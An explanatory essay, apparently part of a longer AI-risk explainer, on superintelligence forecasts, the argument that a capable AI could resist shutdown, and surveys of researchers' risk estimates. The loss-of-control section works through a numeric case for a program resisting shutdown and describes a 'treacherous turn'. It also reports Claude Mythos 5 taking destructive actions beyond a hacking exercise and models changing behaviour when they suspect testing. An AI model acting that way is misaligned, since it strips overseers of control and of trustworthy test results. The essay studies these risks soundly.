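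Their forecasts have also moved a lot in a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the time of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had brought his median date for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the group's best-known scenario, in which superintelligence arrives during 2027. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised this figure to about 75%. The group deserves credit for publishing such checks, but dates that move by years within months are not reliable.

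Forecasters disagree about k. One of the group's older methods used METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) noted that people strongly disagree about whether that trend is "superexponential", meaning that each doubling comes sooner than the last, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 wouldn't end the disagreement. A company could run thousands of copies of it, but they would have to share the same chips for their experiments, so how much faster they could improve AI would depend on how many experiments it takes to find good ideas.

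## Would a superintelligent system escape human control?

Whether a superintelligence arrived quickly or slowly, its makers would want to be able to correct it and switch it off. The argument that they might fail is older than today's chatbots. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out much of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave it its standard form four years later. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, took it up in *Human Compatible* (2019). The bleakest version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The argument has four premises:

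1. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.
2. Many different goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. Training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend.
4. A machine much more capable than its makers could resist their attempts to correct it.

A system has a "goal" here if it reliably picks actions that bring about some outcome, whether or not it feels anything about that outcome.

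Suppose a city trains an AI to run its buses and scores it on how many arrive at their stops on time. It becomes very good at predicting traffic, but that skill doesn't make it care about passengers (premise 1). Buses keep time best when they don't pick anyone up, so it starts skipping stops. The city retrains it with a penalty for complaints. Now it stops wherever someone might complain, which looks like concern for passengers but isn't (premise 3). It also has a reason to avoid being shut down and to seek control of the traffic lights, because both would help it keep more buses on time (premise 2). The city's engineers can replace it now, but they might not be able to if it were far more capable than they are (premise 4).

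### Clever machines with pointless goals

The first premise is known as the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that a mind of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues as an end in itself. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever.

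Many people feel that a truly intelligent being would see how pointless this is. Bostrom's answer depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. But the man could still be brilliant at planning his week, and his plans would then succeed even when they led to agony on a Tuesday.

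Bostrom applies the same reasoning to morality. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be excellent at planning but lack the abilities needed to understand them.

In a 2022 paper, Vincent Müller, who ran the 2012–13 survey with Bostrom, and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a machine that surpasses people in everything should be able to reflect on its goals as people do, whereas the orthogonality thesis covers only skill at reaching goals. This gap in the definitions is real but offers limited reassurance, because a machine can be dangerous through planning and engineering alone, and one that reflected on its goals might well keep them.

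In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs far too much computation for any real computer to run. Bostrom also accepts some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

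The premise is hard to reject in this form, but it establishes very little. Bostrom notes that it concerns which combinations are possible, and a program with the goal of helping bus passengers is as possible as one with the goal of punctuality. The premise removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind, but leaves open which goals a real one would have.

### Why a machine might avoid shutdown

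Omohundro illustrated the second premise with a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win more games. Russell's version is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Keeping its goals may matter more to a program than surviving. If the city plans to retrain the bus program to care about fuel instead, the program can predict that its successor won't put punctuality first.

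Giving a system a modest goal may not keep it under control. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count. It would have no reason to stop unless checking had some downside or it had a better use for those resources.

How strong is the reason to resist shutdown? Suppose the bus program expects a million punctual arrivals next year if it keeps running, and 900,000 if the city switches it off and brings back its human dispatchers. If it cooperates, there is a 20% chance that the city will switch it off. Cooperation is therefore worth

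0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 900,000 = 980,000 arrivals.

If the program resists, it succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, the city is certain to switch it off. Resisting is worth 900,000 + 100,000 × s. This equals the value of cooperating when s is 0.8, so the program does better by cooperating unless its chance of success is above 80%.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned during training and shows other priorities once it is capable enough. Its goal stays the same throughout, but it cooperates while it is weak and resists once it is strong enough. Years of good behaviour by weak systems would therefore be poor evidence of how strong ones would behave.

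By the same calculation, the program would not resist if the dispatchers did just as well as it did, if it cared only about today's buses, or if it put enough weight on obeying the city. Omohundro's claim was conditional too, since by "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge, and he points out that most people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

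### Do drives for power come from evolution?

LeCun and Pinker think this reasoning projects human nature onto machines. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people connect intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were social primates who could use intelligence to gain status, but that intelligence alone produces no wish to dominate. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are very intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating others. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation, and that an engineer can build a machine to solve problems without giving it the ambitions of an alpha male.

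They are right that it is a mistake to expect a machine to hate people or enjoy power, as many films do. But Bostrom's own paper opens by warning against assuming that machines have human passions, and says that an artificial mind need not care about survival for its own sake. The bus program avoids shutdown because shutdown delays buses. Russell gave LeCun much the same reply in a 2019 online debate, using the coffee robot as his example.

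LeCun answered that engineers would add further objectives when they discovered bad behaviour, much as societies pass laws. He has since proposed building guardrails into a machine's objectives, so that it can choose only plans that satisfy them. This argument is better than the one about evolution, and it has moved the dispute to the third premise, because it works only if engineers can give the machine the objectives they intend and notice in time what they left out.

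Today's models also complicate the evolutionary argument because they learn from an enormous amount of text by people, who did evolve and who write constantly about survival, rivalry and power. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit its motives. A language model could pick up some human patterns of behaviour, including kindness, from its training text, even though it isn't a copy of a brain.

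### How much the philosophers leave standing

Several philosophers have tested instrumental convergence with decision theory, the mathematics of choice. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more options later. He finds no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the tendencies he did find only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

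Christian Tarsney is somewhat more sympathetic. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), he finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that it is not always possible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. Control of the traffic lights may be more useful to the bus program than a billion dollars, but it would be nearly useless to a program that trades shares. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, because such power would be useful for nearly any goal.

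One reply to Gallow is that companies don't pick goals at random. They train agents to persist through long tasks because customers want that, and an agent can't finish a task once someone switches it off. But companies also train their models to accept correction, so the fact that goals aren't random could support either side of the argument. Bostrom had already conceded that competition between powerful agents might change the analysis in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend".

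The philosophers' work makes it hard to assume that a superintelligence would seek power by default, simply because it is rational. A more limited claim still holds, which is that a capable agent with a long-term goal and no strong commitment to human control would sometimes gain by resisting that control. How often real systems would fit that description depends on their training.

### Getting the goal that training aimed at

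Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their argument on the claim that developers never directly choose what a model will want, because training rewards behaviour. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar provided energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody who knew only that selection favours survival and reproduction would have predicted that people would buy sweetener without calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's preferences to be related to its training in equally odd ways, and they expect few of those preferences to depend on human welfare.

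Evolution is a poor model of an AI company in some ways, because it has no foresight and had no way to check whether early humans were developing the right tastes. Developers can test a model every week and retrain it. Models trained on human writing also start with a good grasp of what people mean. Pinker finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world and still misunderstand an instruction about paperclips.

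However, a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its researchers found signs in the model's internal workings that it was aware the actions were "transgressive" as it took them, so at least some failures don't come from misunderstanding.

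Britain's AISI saw a more serious case that summer, when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, whereas the incidents at Anthropic described earlier depended on someone connecting a model to the internet by mistake. The usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

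Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames this case and the earlier ones partly on poor security and partly on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". The second fault is close to what the bus program does. It supports the premise that training can miss its target even at a company that tries hard to hit it. It is much weaker evidence for the preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, because the model was still pursuing the task it had been given and may have had no goals beyond it.

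### Who holds the switch

Russell thinks engineers have been giving machines the wrong kind of goal. In his view, a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. He and three colleagues worked out one consequence of this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

Suppose the bus program has a new timetable and estimates a 60% chance that residents would like it, which counts as +10, and a 40% chance that they would hate it, which counts as −10. If it introduces the timetable at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or +2. If it lets the residents decide, and they always judge correctly, a bad timetable never runs and the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or +6, so the program does better by leaving the decision, and the switch, with them.

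This result is elegant because the program accepts human control for the sake of its own goal. But people make mistakes. If residents judge correctly with probability a, letting them decide is worth 10a − 4, which beats +2 only if a is above 0.6. So the program should defer as long as the residents judge the timetable more reliably than it does. A superintelligence would probably judge most consequences better than people, so its reason to defer could weaken just when people most needed it to defer. People might still know better than it does what they want, though perhaps not forever. And nobody has shown how to train a large model to have Russell's kind of goal, which leads back to the third premise.

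In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to exploit fully because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. They expect institutions to adopt AI at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to act on the world, which depends on what people allow it to do. A transport authority, for example, wouldn't let a new program control the traffic lights until it had run one bus route safely for a year. They argue that audits, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes can keep people in charge even if the program's goals are slightly wrong.

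Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines could become vastly better than people at everything a takeover would require. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. These skills would be important to a machine trying to hold on to power, and they are hard to practise on problems with checkable answers.

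This account is persuasive for hospitals, banks and bus companies, and the record of 2026 partly supports it for AI companies too, since both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models that worried them. But the most capable models start work inside the companies that make them, long before slow adoption elsewhere can offer any protection. OpenAI's agents were already doing several days of work for each day its researchers worked. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also showed that agents sometimes have access that nobody decided to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that these were failures of ordinary security, which companies know how to fix. Even if that is right, it is unclear whether companies will fix them faster than the models improve.

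The fourth premise is the hardest to test because no superintelligence exists yet. Being more capable doesn't always bring control. A hospital's best surgeon can't overrule the manager who schedules the operating theatre, and the bus program can't move a bus if someone has taken the keys. But nobody knows how large an advantage a system would need to win against careful people, and MIRI holds that nobody should build a superintelligence to find out.

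### What limited the risk in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that current systems showed early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, but not at a level that would make it possible. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use. The report predates Mythos 5 and the summer's incidents, so its finding describes a weaker generation of models.

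By late summer, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, defends that rating in detail. It argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that nobody has noticed. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

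In October, METR reviewed this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

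Its authors called the review "relatively lightweight", and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. The reasoning is still important. A bus program that cooperates because it would lose a fight is safe for now, but the city could learn little from its good behaviour about what a stronger version would do.

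Safety that depends on a model's limited capability lasts only as long as those limits do. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The same month, METR (2026) judged the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

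Models newer than Mythos 5 have behaved better in tests. Anthropic and the AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low with Mythos 5.2.

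The improvement could come from better training, or from the model recognising tests and behaving well in them. METR (2026) had warned in March that such awareness in an earlier Claude model could weaken assessments of alignment. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AISI disagree about which explanation fits the newer models.

Mythos 5.2 often seems to notice when it is being tested. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings for signs that this awareness had affected a real choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

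How often a model suspects it is being tested affects what its test results imply. Suppose a hypothetical model breaks the rules in 3% of test runs, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 40% of runs, it must break the rules in 5% of the others (3/60), which is worse but not alarming. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, it must break the rules in 60% of the others (3/5). Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for Mythos 5.2 without knowing how suspicion affects its behavior, and there may be no effect. The model might even behave worse when it thinks nothing is real, as a person might drive more recklessly in a racing game than on a road.

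## What surveys of AI researchers show

No experiment can yet show whether people would keep control of a superintelligence, so the opinions of people who build AI matter more than they would in a settled science. Pollsters have surveyed very different groups, and small differences in wording have shifted some predicted dates by decades.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a poll by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom, who sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, of whom 170 (31%) responded. At the time, some people expected dangerous machines within decades, others called the idea science fiction, and nobody knew how many experts held each view.

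| Group | Invited | Answered | Average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in the 2012 AGI conference | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, defined in this poll as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. One in six said the chance would never reach 90%.

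Respondents then assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed and estimated how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited authors gave lower median estimates of 5% and 50%.

The figures in the table's last column come from a question about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave 18% to the worst outcome and 13% to "on balance bad", for a total of 31%.

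That 18% depends heavily on who answered. Two-thirds of the respondents came from the two conferences, and people who attend a conference about AGI usually already think AGI is important. If each group had counted equally, the average would have been 14%. The most-cited authors are probably the best guide to mainstream opinion at the time, but only 29 of the 100 replied.

### Eighty Fellows and two headlines

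In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled the Fellows of the AAAI, researchers whom the society has honoured for long records of important work. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of 193 Fellows, 80 answered (41%):

- In the next 10 years: nobody
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 6 people (7.5%)
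- In more than 25 years: 54 people (67.5%)
- Never: 20 people (25%)

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two answers and concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also criticised Müller and Bostrom's poll for its choice of respondents.

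Two months later the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They argued that a person can worry about superintelligence without thinking it is close. They also complained that Etzioni had ignored what Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought of the consequences. More than half of those respondents had given at least a 15% chance that HLMI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

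Etzioni's headline figure combines the last two answers in his survey. Combining the middle two instead shows that 75% of the Fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. Both totals include the 54 people who said "more than 25 years", some of whom may have meant 2045 and others 2500.

Even Müller and Bostrom's respondents would mostly have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016, like those 54. Their median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2040, and they thought superintelligence could take up to thirty more years after that. Etzioni would have counted anyone with those views among the people who saw no threat.

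Very few of the AAAI Fellows in Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll, who are among the field's most honoured researchers, expected superintelligence within 25 years. The poll can't support his headline that experts don't consider superintelligence a threat, because he didn't ask whether it would be one. A Fellow who expected an uncontrollable superintelligence in two hundred years would have given the same answer as one who expected an obedient one in thirty. The poll doesn't show that the Fellows were worried either, and Dafoe and Russell had to rely on an older poll for evidence that experts were concerned.

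### The same survey, four times

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran almost the same survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites everyone it can reach who recently published at leading venues. These were two machine-learning conferences at first, and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023. The first survey had 352 respondents and the second 738. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered.

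Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents, taken together, gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, using the strict definition of HLMI that covers every task. The 1,714 people who answered had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The researchers arrived at 2047 by turning each person's three estimates into a curve that shows the chance of HLMI rising over time, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. That year is not the middle respondent's answer. If three people put the chance by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by then. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement calls.

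The dates also depended on how AI Impacts asked for them. Half the respondents gave the chance of HLMI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. These are two ways of describing the same belief, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years and the second group's within 17. AI Impacts doesn't know which is more accurate, so it weighted them equally.

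A larger gap appeared when 774 respondents considered occupations instead of tasks. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, which is 69 years after the corresponding date for tasks. The two milestones should arrive at about the same time, because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that can do every task should be able to do a surgeon's job, for example.

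A journalist can truthfully report that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2047, or that they don't expect this until the next century, depending on which question is cited. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't claim to know the reason. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have had physical work in mind, or have imagined hospitals actually replacing their surgeons, although the question told them to ignore whether the technology would be adopted.

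Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date, since the wording has stayed nearly the same. The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it moved to 2047, after a year in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The equivalent date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier between the same two surveys. AI Impacts also invited researchers from more venues in 2023, but found that this had little effect on the answers.

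Respondents disagreed widely about dates, perhaps more than they realised. Of 671 respondents, only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest.

The fourth survey, conducted in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts didn't publish the full report, "ESPAI2024", until September 2026. Its website calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 survey was much larger. The title is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so expected dates had evidently moved earlier again.

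At least one forecast, however, seems to have moved later. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. The median date in the 2024 survey was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The difference may be partly due to method, since the 2023 figure comes from averaged curves. It hardly matters now, because an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Problems, in November 2026.

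### Five per cent or sixteen?

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, nearly every respondent answered two questions about human extinction. They first divided 100% probability among the possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022. Near the end of the survey, they answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

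| Probability of... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances causing this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

The answers about losing control of AI are inconsistent with the others. Losing control is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet respondents asked about it gave higher numbers. Respondents received their questions at random, and with groups this large, the most likely explanation is the wording. People often find a specific story easier to believe than a vague one that includes it. We can therefore learn very little about AI from the difference between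 5% and 10% in this survey.

The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, both the same as in the survey. The two highest answers make up about three-quarters of the total. If the most worried researcher changed her answer from 80% to 10%, the mean would fall to 9.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

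The median answer among the 1,321 respondents was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Since the less worried half gave 5% or less, the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%. "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of disaster" is therefore a poor summary, because it gives only the median of a field in which some people see almost no danger and others think disaster is more likely than not.

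The median better describes a typical researcher, and a few careless or extreme answers can't distort it, but the mean is more useful to someone who has to act without knowing which researchers are right. If she treats them all as equally likely to be right, her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe should be the average of theirs, 16.2%. The survey can't show whether the people who answered 80% are as likely to be right as the others.

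Many researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

The 5% median has been fairly consistent across AI Impacts' own surveys. However, Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% with a similar question, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

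### What else researchers have told pollsters

A survey by University College London (UCL) seems to contradict these results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) thought a few powerful voices dominated public debate and wanted to find out whether that debate represented researchers' opinions. According to Tech Brew (2025), 4,260 people responded in the summer of 2024. Of these, 54% said AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks.

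The UCL team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted thousands of written replies by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that the existential threat is not most researchers' main worry.

The two surveys could both be right. A researcher can put the chance of human extinction at 5% and still write "misinformation" when asked for only her biggest worry. AI Impacts' respondents also worried about nearer problems. More than half thought that each of six scenarios, including the spread of false information and worsening inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The UCL result is evidence against the claim that most AI researchers think about extinction all the time.

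The AAAI surveyed its community for a panel report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. Most of the 475 respondents were academics. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. The figure, which sceptics often quote, doesn't rule out AGI from other approaches. It also depends on what counts as a current approach. Under the question's wording, a model that practises on millions of problems and checks its own proofs with Lean could count as a scaled-up chatbot or a new kind of system.

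In the same survey, 70% opposed halting research on AGI until there was a way to control it fully. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). The two results are compatible, because a person can want companies to slow down without wanting them to stop, and the combined figure doesn't show how many favoured each. Without details of the sample and the exact question, the new survey is weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

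For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about common arguments and ideas in AI safety. They tended to fall into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the main argument for expecting machines to resist shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field took this to suggest that explanations of AI safety should begin with the basic concepts.

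His result may also arise because people don't read much about dangers they already consider far-fetched. Most astronomers couldn't define the technical terms of astrology, and nobody treats that as evidence for astrology. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to teach the ideas to sceptical experts and see how many changed their minds. With 111 respondents, the survey is also too small to show how common each view is in the field.

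### Who answers, and who throws the email away

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't respond. If worried people were more likely to take part, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

Surveying a different group can change the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard whose audience answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The wording differed slightly and the audience answered more than two years later, but much of the difference probably came from the kind of people who choose to attend an event on existential risk.

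Response bias among researchers would have to be smaller than that, and we can estimate roughly how much it could matter. In the discussion below *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader suggested writing to only about 4,000 researchers and paying them more, so that a larger share would answer. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, asked how large the bias could be and considered the case in which people concerned about risk are three times as likely to answer as people who aren't.

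About 40 of every 100 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If Christiano's ratio were right, we would have to divide those 40 by three, leaving about 13 for every 60 who were less concerned. The true share would then be about 18% (13 out of 73) rather than 40%.

Grace doubts that the bias is anywhere near this large. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that the survey would mention extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and response rates were similar. A response rate of 15% is also fairly normal for such a large mailing, and the UCL survey's was 4%. Grace has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the difference is large.

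Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, which at most meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Activists can't have produced that result, because they would have been among the roughly 10% of all respondents who said they had thought about the subject a great deal.

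Leaving out the activists helps rule out bias from their answers, but it doesn't correct for any researchers who may have skipped the survey because they think the whole subject is silly. Grace knows of a few people who avoided the survey because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and two of the twelve who replied said it was partly because they worried about what such research would lead to. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to measure this bias. Grace agrees that it would help to pay some people much more than the usual $50 and compare their answers with everyone else's.

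Even if every researcher who ignored the 2023 invitation would have answered 0%, more than 1,300 published AI researchers, about one in fifteen of those invited, would still put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Some people who work in AI therefore do take the danger seriously, contrary to what people used to say.

### Leading questions and borrowed numbers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, received an invitation to the 2023 survey but declined after looking at the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. For some questions, respondents also had to assume that HLMI would one day exist, which not every researcher believes.

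He has a point about the assumption. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, would answer 10% to a question that assumes HLMI, even though their overall estimate of that danger would be 2%. But the three direct questions in the table don't assume HLMI, and their medians were no lower. Grace adds that half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

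Asking for a percentage may also lead people to give answers that are far too high. People who think a disaster is almost impossible might write "5%" because it sounds small. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered without this help.

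Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, and she finds it hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and they can't all have meant "practically never". Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had had more time to notice such a mistake, but their numbers were similar to or slightly higher than those of respondents who hadn't.

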